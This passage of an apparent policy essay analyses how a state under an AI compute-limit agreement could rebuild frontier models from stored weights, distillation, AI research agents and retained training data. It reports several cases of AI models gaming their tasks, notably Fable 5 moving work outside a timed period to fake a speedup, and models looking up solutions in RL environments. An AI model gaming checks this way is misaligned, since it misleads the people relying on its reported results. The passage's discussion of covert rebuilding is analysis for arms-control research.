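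The model also needs suitable chips and software. Kimi K3's four-bit number format runs directly on Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. Older H100s and H200s can load the file but have to convert the numbers while the model runs, according to Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs. Future chips might likewise handle today's formats poorly. The weights don't include instructions for combining them, so a state needs a program that matches the network's design. Kimi K3 uses two recent methods for passing information through the network, and a program written for older models could not run it until someone added those methods. If the state had kept the program with the weights, adapting it to new chips would probably be much easier than remaking Fogbank was.

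Better training methods also make stored weights less valuable, because replacing the model takes less compute. In the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, three years of progress at g = 3 cut the training run to about five days. The stored file would still save the state about four months, but nearly all of that would be preparation time.

Stored weights are worth much more to a covert project. With 1,000 H100s, the same training run would still take 18 months, but those chips are more than enough to run several copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. A small project with the weights could therefore use a model long before it could train one. If efficiency improved more slowly under the limits, the weights would keep more of their value.

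### Training an old model further

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how much additional training can improve stored weights. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model from the published weights of Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of Kimi K3. Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then gave the model programming tasks in simulated work environments and rewarded good solutions.

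On Cursor's benchmark, drawn from its engineers' real work, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3. That put Composer 2 ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at 58.2, and just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 63.9. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is less clear, because Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's measurements but 73.0 in Moonshot's. All three tests involve programming or similar computer work, so they don't show whether the model improved at anything else.

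Cursor also needed a lot of compute to get these gains. A Cursor employee said publicly that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, VentureBeat reports. Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had, and reusing the weights saved it only about a quarter of the total. Cursor used the same weights again for Composer 2.5, but according to The Decoder, 85 percent of the compute for that model went into Cursor's additional training, so reusing the weights saved only 15 percent.

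Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced that the company was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. The compute in the Kimi base would be only about 1.5 percent of that total, so Cursor had little to gain from reusing it. A state that wanted to go far beyond its old frontier would also gain little from reusing its old weights. The compute used to train them is fixed, so it makes up a smaller share of the total as the new model's compute grows.

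Smaller improvements can be quick. Mistral, a French developer, spent three weeks on extra training for its trillion-weight Large 4 model before publishing the weights in October 2026. The extra training raised its scores in coding and cyber defence, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

### When starting from scratch works better

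An old model can also be a worse starting point than a new network. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained small language models in two stages, in more than 450 runs. In the second stage, they either gave the model a new kind of data, such as code, or enlarged it and continued with the old data. The final prediction error, L, followed this equation:

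L = A × D1^(−a) × D2^(−b + c log D1) + E

D1 and D2 are the amounts of data in the first and second stages. E is the error that no amount of training can remove, and A, a, b and c are positive constants. A larger D1 gives the second stage a better start, but it also moves the exponent of D2 closer to zero, so error falls more slowly as second-stage data is added. For example, ten times as much second-stage data cuts the removable error by 21 percent if the exponent is −0.10, but by only 11 percent if it is −0.05.

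Liew and Kato then doubled the size of a model with half a billion weights and compared it with a new model of the same final size. The enlarged model was better after a short second stage, but the new one overtook it with longer training. The equation also predicts that a lightly trained base will eventually beat a heavily trained one. Liew and Kato could not confirm this, because the differences became too small to distinguish from random variation.

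A state's best stored model would already be heavily trained, so it would give a project a good start but improve relatively slowly with further training. This suits a covert project that can do only a little more training. An open programme with plenty of chips would sooner reach the point where training a new model from scratch gave better results.

Enlargement did better in other experiments, mostly because of differences in how compute was counted. *μpscaling small models* (2026) enlarged a small GPT-2-type model and trained it until it matched a larger one trained from scratch. This took 17 percent of the compute that the larger model had needed, or 45 percent with the small model's original training included. For an image-recognition network, the figure with the original training included was 75 percent. A state with stored weights does not need to repeat the original training, so the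 17 percent figure is the relevant one.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests, reported in *Beyond Sunk Costs*. They began with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The model had 17 billion weights, and they had trained it on 600 billion tokens. They doubled the number of layers by copying each one in place and trained the model on 300 billion more tokens. They then doubled the number of experts, which brought the model to 70 billion weights, and trained it on another 100 billion tokens.

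The enlarged model averaged 64.2 percent on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.0 percent for a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute. In smaller experiments, the advantage mostly disappeared when Wang and colleagues also counted the compute used to train the original model. They found that more training before enlargement led to a better final model. This seems to conflict with Liew and Kato, but Wang and colleagues' second stage was fairly short, and the equation also predicts a better result from a heavily trained base when D2 is small.

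Which checkpoint a state has kept may matter too. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining. Wang and colleagues recommend enlarging a checkpoint from before this final phase, because later checkpoints gave little extra benefit in their experiments and may need careful retuning. A state with a full set of checkpoints might therefore have a better starting point than one with only the finished model.

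Enlarging a trained model also saves training time only up to a point. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, tested the technique on models with up to 1.2 billion weights. Doubling the size saved time most reliably, while beyond a certain increase, a model trained from scratch did at least as well. The advantage was clearest when the enlarged model was trained on fewer than 20 tokens per weight, and it faded as training continued. They note that developers rarely use the technique for production models.

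All of these experiments were far below frontier scale. Even Wang and colleagues' 17-billion-weight base took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP to train, roughly one seventy-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Cursor's decision to start again is evidence from a much larger model, but it's a single case, and the company didn't explain its reasons.

Enlarging a stored model also limits a state to the old network's design, because the usual methods need a smaller model of the same family. If researchers found a successor to the transformer while the limits lasted, the old weights would probably not fit it. The state would then have to train the new network from scratch, though it could still use the old model to produce some of the training data.

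## Rebuilding with the help of permitted models

Answers from an old model, whether banned or permitted, can help train a network of any design. Under the MIRI draft, a state that wanted a more capable model could train it on answers from existing AI services, which would save training compute. It could also use those services to do AI research, which would save skilled labour and might speed up the search for better methods.

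### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer gives the teacher a large set of questions or tasks, collects its answers and trains the student to reproduce them.

Language models write one token at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let p be the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's. If the developer has only the teacher's text, the student's error on each token is

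L = −log q(y)

where y is the token the teacher wrote. The error is zero if the student was certain of y, and it grows as q(y) falls. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error over all the answers.

A developer who can also see the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them:

L = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. Suppose there are three candidates. The teacher gives them probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, and the student gives them 40, 40 and 20 percent. With natural logarithms, the error is 0.18, and it falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The student now learns more from each token, because it sees the probability the teacher gave each alternative as well as which token the teacher chose.

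In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher grades every token of it. Developers usually swap the two models in the formula:

L = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v))

This penalises the student for favouring tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. It corrects the student's own mistakes, many of which would never appear in the teacher's writing. On-policy distillation also provides far more feedback per attempt than reinforcement learning, which typically gives one score for the whole attempt. The Hugging Face article *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that, for Alibaba's Qwen3, on-policy distillation took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

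The choice of method depends on access to the teacher. A state that holds the teacher's weights can compute the probabilities itself and use any of the three formulas, but one that only rents the model from a foreign company may get only text.

### How much capability a student keeps

DistilBERT, a small language model that Hugging Face released in 2019, was an early success. It kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, Google's BERT, on a set of language tests. Training it took about 3 percent of the GPU-hours used for RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT. BERT and its relatives mostly classified text or picked out answers from a passage, which is much easier than what developers now expect of a student model.

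DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, is a better guide. In 2025, DeepSeek used R1's written solutions to train several smaller models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Ho, compares their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA):

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
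| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student did well on MATH, the easiest of the three, but scored almost two-thirds lower than the teacher on AIME. On GPQA, where each question has four options, it did not do much better than guessing.

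The training itself took little compute. Ho estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. At six FLOP per weight per token, training the 32B student on that many tokens would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or a little over two days on eight H100s at half speed. That is less than a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. But the students were Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already pretrained, so a state would need a capable pretrained model before it could distil with so little compute.

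Ho tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves overall. The models distilled from R1 reached their GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute than other models, and their MATH scores with orders of magnitude less. Because the savings differed so much between the two tests, he doubted that either test represented general ability and looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so the sixfold saving in tokens is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. However, the mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

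Ho tentatively concludes from this patchy evidence that distillation can cut compute several-fold across a broad range of tasks. He would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities.

### When a student can surpass its teacher

Imitation alone doesn't train a student to become better than its teacher, because all three formulas reach their minimum when the student behaves as the teacher does, including its mistakes. To train a better student, the developer needs some source of information besides the teacher.

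One such source is a check on the answers. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of five, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance of at least one correct solution. The developer can train the student only on solutions that pass the check, and the student may then solve such problems more reliably than the teacher does in a single attempt. This works for mathematics problems with known answers and for programs that the developer can test, but it provides no solutions to problems that the teacher never solves.

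Reinforcement learning can go further, because the student makes its own attempts and earns a reward when one passes the check, so it could find a solution that the teacher would never have produced. Distillation makes reinforcement learning easier to start. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a model that has learned from good solutions can solve more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning, so it has more successes to learn from.

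Distillation can also combine the strengths of several teachers. According to Hugging Face, many developers in 2026 train separate copies of one model with reinforcement learning, each in a single field such as mathematics or programming, and then distil them all into one student. Nvidia used more than ten teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra. The student can be better overall than any of its teachers, even if it doesn't surpass each specialist in its own field. The teachers are usually the same size as the student. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used the same model as teacher and student, but added a hint to the teacher's instructions.

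When no automatic check exists, a developer can use a strong model to judge the student's work. The student can then improve only as far as the judge can tell good work from bad. Checking a sum takes little ability, but CNAS points out that judging whether a large program has been correctly converted into another programming language takes a very capable model.

So a state could use permitted models to build a model better than any of them, most easily in mathematics and programming, but most of the improvement would have to come from further training. That training can be expensive, as it was for Cursor's Composer 2. Ho expects that companies that distil will still need to do large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

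### The dispute over Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to distil them without permission. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. In April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum describing "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, mainly by organisations in China.

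CNAS argues that Chinese companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it didn't work. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who complained that Chinese companies rely on "shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice was widespread. This is decent evidence that distillation helps, but it gives little indication of how much. If a rival's answers were cheap, a company might well collect them even for a modest benefit.

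The quantity of data is also large. If the total Lambert estimates were split equally, each company would have 8 to 21 times the roughly 6.4 billion tokens used for one stage of DeepSeek-R1's training. CNAS overstates the difference, calculating that each company's share would be larger by orders of magnitude.

CNAS acknowledges that nobody has directly measured the effect of distillation. An outside researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that the companies keep private. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either, because Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas such as programming, which may be easy to distil but may also be where Chinese developers have put in more effort.

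Ho doubts that distillation is enough to close the gap. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. He guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but doesn't remove it. Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, and the leading companies can keep their best models to themselves. This is compatible with CNAS's claim that distillation helps China remain a fast follower.

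Even a several-fold saving in compute could be valuable to a state that was rebuilding. In the earlier example, a covert project with 10,000 H100s needed four years to repeat Grok 4's training run. If distillation cut the compute by a factor of four (an illustrative figure), the project would need one year. However, this saving comes only once and equals about 15 months of algorithmic progress at g = 3. Some estimates of g, including Scher's, already cover distilled models, so multiplying them by a separate distillation factor would count part of the saving twice.

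A state that openly left an agreement might also lose access to its teacher model, because foreign companies could cut it off. It would then have to rely on answers it had already collected, or on models whose weights it held. Open-weight models would remain available, although they trail the best closed ones. Before the state left, companies could try to make their models' answers less useful for training, but *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

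### Permitted models as research workers

Leading AI companies now use their models as coding agents, which write programs and run experiments with little supervision. OpenAI estimates how often these agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the agents' abilities may have improved less than these figures suggest.

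Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so 3.1 days of agent work do not equal the work of three extra researchers.

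These figures measure activity, much of which could make little difference to the next model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an eleven-week investigation into whether AI was speeding up progress. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known website, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times.

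METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

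If AI accounts for about 80 percent of a doubling in the pace of progress, its assistance makes progress roughly 1.8 times as fast. METR did not publish an estimate of the effect on training efficiency, but if it were the same, a g of 3 would become about 7, and a model as capable as Grok 4 would fit under the MIRI draft's cap after a little over three years instead of 5.7.

### Small models and frozen frontier models

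How much of this help would remain available under an agreement depends on which models it permits. A strict agreement might allow only small models, while a cap only on new training would let people keep using today's frontier models at their current level of ability.

Tests on small training problems suggest that only recent frontier models can improve on what human experts have already done. METR (2026) gave agents a record-holding program from the NanoGPT speedrun and asked them to improve it. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains.

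METR then compared the cost of using agents with the cost of human labour. It estimated that human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent improvement. METR spent more than $10,000 on the agents, but they were better value than people only up to a budget of at most about $3,000. METR concluded that agents working alone did not dramatically speed up progress on this problem.

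The research group Fulcrum found a similar divide between model generations. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes its test, which was to train an image-recognition network to 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible on one GPU. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the best existing program. Anthropic's Fable 5 cut the time by 7.6 percent, from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds, mainly by starting with smaller images. Researchers had long used this technique on a larger image dataset, but not in the public record attempts for this one. Opus 4.8 also came up with the idea, but wrongly treated it as already part of an earlier record.

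Fable's result is relevant to rebuilding because it came from applying a known method to a new problem, as did most of the human gains in the NanoGPT speedrun. If a state resumed large training runs after years of limits, agents might do much of the work of testing the methods that had accumulated.

A model small enough to comply with a strict cap would probably be much less help. GPT-5 took about a hundred times as much training compute as the MIRI draft allows, yet it could not improve the speedrun record. At g = 3, a model as capable as GPT-5 would fit under the cap only after about four years. Small models could still clean data, write routine code and grade answers that are easy to check. Distillation would help them more with the narrow skills shown in their teacher models' outputs than with the broad knowledge that research requires.

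A frozen frontier model would be useful from the first day and would remain available, but it might run out of things to discover. METR compares agents to apple pickers who work quickly at first but can reach only some of the branches, however many pickers there are. If that is right, a frozen model's contribution would shrink over a long agreement unless people supplied new ideas. The choice of which model to freeze would also matter a good deal. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers spent eight hours trying to speed up a training program, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's final result after about 4.4 hours.

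### Why limits on human researchers become weaker

An agreement can slow the search for better methods by restricting what researchers may work on, as the MIRI draft would. Such restrictions depend on the research needing many skilled people, because governments can identify them and might notice if a secret programme recruited them. AI agents could weaken the restrictions by doing some of this work, since a state can run as many copies of an agent as its chips allow, whereas training a person, such as a nuclear weapons designer, can take years.

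A survey of OpenAI staff, reported by EconoTimes, gives a rough idea of how many people agents can replace. Given a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would rather lose 40 percent of the team's headcount than its frontier coding agents. Taken literally, this suggests that a covert project that needed 100 people without agents might manage with about 60. A smaller team would need fewer recruits and have fewer people who could reveal the secret.

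Agents may also replace some of the help that experienced colleagues provide. OpenAI reports that agents are good at fixing problems with its research systems. Several of its teams held regular sessions to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Help from agents would shorten preparation, which would otherwise take longer as people forget how to do the work.

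People still have to supervise the agents. In Fulcrum's test, Fable 5 repeatedly made its program look faster without improving the training, for example by moving work outside the timed period. The automatic timing showed a 22 percent improvement, almost three times the real improvement. Fulcrum expects that models alone would have some difficulty training a frontier model from start to finish, because their developers can't write a specification without loopholes for such a large project. An inexperienced team might not notice false gains until it had used months of computing on them.

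Agents also need chips for their experiments. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, although METR thought its setup was inefficient. A covert project with 1,000 H100s would have to divide them between running agents, testing ideas and training the banned model, while an open programme with 100,000 could do all three at once.

To restrict automated research, inspectors would have to monitor the activity of permitted models as well as people. Much of AI research consists of writing and testing code, so it may be hard to distinguish from ordinary programming. A rule that covered only the most capable model might also shift the work to other models. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted use of its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but growth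 in reinforcement learning on other models offset about 85 percent of the decline.

All of this assumes that people still lead the research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what would happen if AI could do all of it. Each improvement in software would produce better automated researchers, which could then find the next improvement sooner. Forethought argues that this could plausibly lead to far more capable AI within months, even on a fixed stock of chips, and would quickly make rules based on compute outdated. Running experiments and waiting for training would slow the process, though Forethought thinks better methods could shorten both.

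A state with such a system could surpass the old frontier without first assembling a large research team, so an agreement that left one in use would delay the state little. No model is known to be that capable. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July 2026, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

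## Retained training data and the systems that produce it

A rebuilding project would still need training data even if AI agents did most of the research. Assembling that data is part of the preparation, and better data lowers the compute required. A state can store data as easily as weights, so it could stop large training runs and still keep most of the data it would need for the next one.

### What a laboratory keeps

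| Stored material | How developers get it | What is slow or costly to remake |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | Software downloads billions of pages, extracts the text and discards most of it | Little, unless the original pages have gone |
| Licensed text | Publishers and other owners sell access to books and archives | New contracts |
| Expert-written data | Doctors, lawyers and programmers write questions and worked answers | The experts' time |
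| Synthetic data | An existing model writes new text or rewrites old text | Little, if a good enough model is available |
| Human ratings | People compare a model's answers and mark the better one | The raters' time |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Engineers build simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring | Scoring that a model can't cheat |
| Data-processing code | Engineers write programs to collect, clean and mix all of this | The experiments that revealed which settings work |

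Leading companies publish little about their data, but *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of turning web pages into training data. The team started with every page from before 2023 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which came to 200 billion documents, or 370 terabytes of compressed text. Their software extracted the readable text from each page, applied simple rules to remove spam and deleted duplicates. A small classifier then scored the remaining documents, and the team kept the top tenth. The final dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens. At the same compression, it would fill about 6 terabytes, roughly four times the size of Kimi K3's weights.

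Most of the software is public, so the valuable part is knowing how to set it up. When the team trained the classifier to prefer text that resembled Wikipedia, the resulting language model scored 35.7 on a set of 22 tests. When they trained it to prefer instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, the score was 41.0. That finding can be stated in a sentence, but it came out of a series of 416 training experiments.

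Filtering web text again would probably add little time to a rebuild. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that selecting data for one small model, including experiments, took about 6,800 GPU-hours, or 15 percent of the total for data and training.

### Expert work and simulated tasks

Data that people write or check by hand is much more expensive. Recruiters offer lawyers up to $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which supplies such experts, earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), which cites The Information. About 91 percent came from AI model developers, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts. Developers also buy recordings of people at work. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese trade report, prices one recording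 of a complete work process at about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500).

A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated setting in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a folder of code. Each task in it has an instruction and a grader. For example, the instruction might be to fix a bug, and the grader would run tests to check that the program now works.

Epoch AI's *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, January 2026) draws on interviews with 18 people in this industry. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee put a good copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between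 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Compute is still a much larger expense, projected at $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026.

Money may not make this work go much faster. Models can cheat on these tasks, much as Fable 5 did in Fulcrum's test. They can, for instance, look up the solution in a later version of the code, and developers need many rounds of testing to prevent this. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts were fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Even well-known tasks can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and 硅星人Pro reports that 59 percent of 138 tasks sampled from it had real faults. A state that kept a large library of tested tasks would therefore avoid a lot of slow work as well as the purchase price.

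### Data as an explanation of algorithmic progress

Better data may explain much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, credits the best argument for this to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He thinks the data is the main reason. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resembled the tests.

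Millidge says he is relying on experience and has no detailed evidence. Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so some of its advantage came from extra compute. He also cites spending on training data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell.

Ho adds that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than methods that save more compute at larger scales. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise attributes a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 to better environments. But Ho is not convinced that better data is enough to explain the pace of progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

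The explanation also fits some estimates better than others. The older figure of 2.8 for g comes from tests of how well models predict text, and data that resembles exam questions would probably do little to improve those predictions. Such data could have contributed far more to the higher estimates, which rely on benchmark scores. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data in their experiments on scale, so their results can't show whether the explanation is correct.

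If Millidge is even partly right, some of the progress measured by g is stored in files. A state that kept those files would keep that progress, even if it no longer knew how the progress was made. Without them, it might need more compute than before despite knowing every published method.

### Experiments that change only the data

DataComp-LM measures how much compute a better dataset saves. Li and colleagues fixed the network and training settings at each of five training-run sizes, so that only the data varied. A model with 7 billion weights scored 41.9 on a set of 22 tests after training on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, an existing public dataset. A model of the same size scored 44.1 after training on half as many tokens from the team's own dataset. The better data therefore cut the compute needed by at least half.

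The paper's larger figures come from comparisons with other developers' models. With 280 billion tokens, the team roughly matched the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on these tests, although Meta had used 2 trillion tokens, which took seven times the compute. This is weaker evidence because the two models differed in more than their data. However, the team's web pages all predated 2023, so any gain from them came from better selection rather than newer text.

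A later paper, *BeyondWeb* (2025), reports an even larger saving from mixing in web text that a model had rewritten. It comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. A network with 8 billion weights needed 23.2 billion tokens of this mix to match its performance with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an older public dataset. That is a 7.7-fold saving, or 2.7-fold against the strongest synthetic dataset in the comparison, before counting the compute used for rewriting. DatologyAI did not release the data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tried two of the same rewriting techniques, and neither matched the DataComp-LM dataset, so much of the 7.7-fold saving may come from RedPajama being a weak baseline.

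These figures allow an estimate of how much losing a dataset would lengthen a training run. If the state in the earlier example had to use data that required twice the compute, its run would take 290 days instead of 145. At seven times the compute, it would take nearly three years. The increase could be smaller for a frontier model, because it needs so much text that its developers can't discard as much of it.

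The saving may also shrink as a training run gets longer. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two benefits of selecting data. Selection accelerates learning if the model needs fewer training tokens to reach a given error on the tasks that matter. It advances the model if it lowers the error that the model approaches as the number of tokens grows without limit. They prove that selection can't advance a model if the unselected data already matches those tasks, because training on that data leads to the lowest possible error.

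They then tested this on language models with up to 1.1 billion weights. In one case, where the training data matched the target, five methods of rebalancing seven kinds of text produced prediction errors between 19.66 and 20.17. Using equal amounts of each kind gave 19.71, so the more elaborate methods brought no measurable gain. When selection could correct a mismatch between the training data and the target, the gains lasted up to the largest training runs they tried.

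Stored data is likely to be most valuable where the open web contains little of what a state wants, such as recordings of office work or cyberattack tasks. Well-filtered general text matters more to a covert project, which has to stop training early, than to an open programme that can make up for worse data with more chips.

Data could also keep improving under a deep limit on training compute. In DataComp-LM, the datasets that did best in small training runs usually did best in larger ones too. The smallest runs took 26 hours on one H100, and even a standard run with 7 billion weights used 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. Small models may also be good enough to write much of the data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* cites an earlier comparison in which generators with more than 8 billion weights produced no better pretraining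 data than smaller ones. Ho suggests that a shortage of training compute may hold back data improvements less than it holds back other methods.

### How stored data loses value

Stored data becomes outdated, as stored weights do. A state could add newer pages if websites still allowed it to collect them. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool. Those measures target programs that act for users, so they provide little evidence about the collection of text. But if more sites blocked AI developers, old collections would become harder to replace and update.

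Training environments become outdated as the software they imitate changes. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* packages each environment in a container with the software it needs, so an old task can still run on new machines. But a model trained on a ten-year-old copy of an accounting program might perform poorly on the current version.

Tasks also have to suit the model's ability. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted an initial success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, and one would drop a task once the rate reached about 70 percent. Retained tasks therefore suit a state that is restoring an old model, as long as it has also kept the easier tasks from earlier in training. If the state wanted to surpass the old model, many of those tasks would be too easy to teach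 it much more.

New methods might reduce the value of old data too. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which describes a set of models for comparing datasets, warns that a different network design or way of dividing text into tokens could change which dataset does best. But Li and colleagues found that gains from data were largely independent of training settings, so small changes in method probably matter little. If Byrnes is right that a future kind of AI won't depend on training data for its abilities, stored datasets would be almost worthless to anyone who had that AI.

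A capability that no model has reached may require data that nobody has. Experts can't write worked examples of something no human can do. If a model fails every attempt at a new task, its developers can't tell whether the task is too hard for the model or impossible, unless a person solves it. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because software can check a new answer. In most other fields, a stored library would help a state much more with restoring a capability than with surpassing it.

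### How easily data and environments spread

The AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario treats large libraries of environments as a kind of progress that cannot easily spread. A rival would have to obtain or rebuild the whole library, whereas a new network design can leak in one paper. The scenario therefore suggests that regulations should steer companies towards this kind of progress where possible.

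In the present market, these libraries are less exclusive than that implies, because sellers can sell the same tasks to several developers and charge four or five times as much for exclusive rights. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The purchases include some environments, though nobody has published a separate figure for them. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and win more customers there, including Chinese developers, as Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Data can also leak without being sold. Mercor suffered a 4-terabyte breach, according to 硅星人Pro.

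An agreement could ban such sales, and companies could keep their in-house libraries more secret. These measures would slow an outside state or a small covert group that had no copy, but they would do little to slow a former member that had built its own library. Inspectors would find it as hard to prove that the former member had deleted every copy of its library as to prove that it had deleted every copy of its weights.

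## The engineering know-how needed for large training runs

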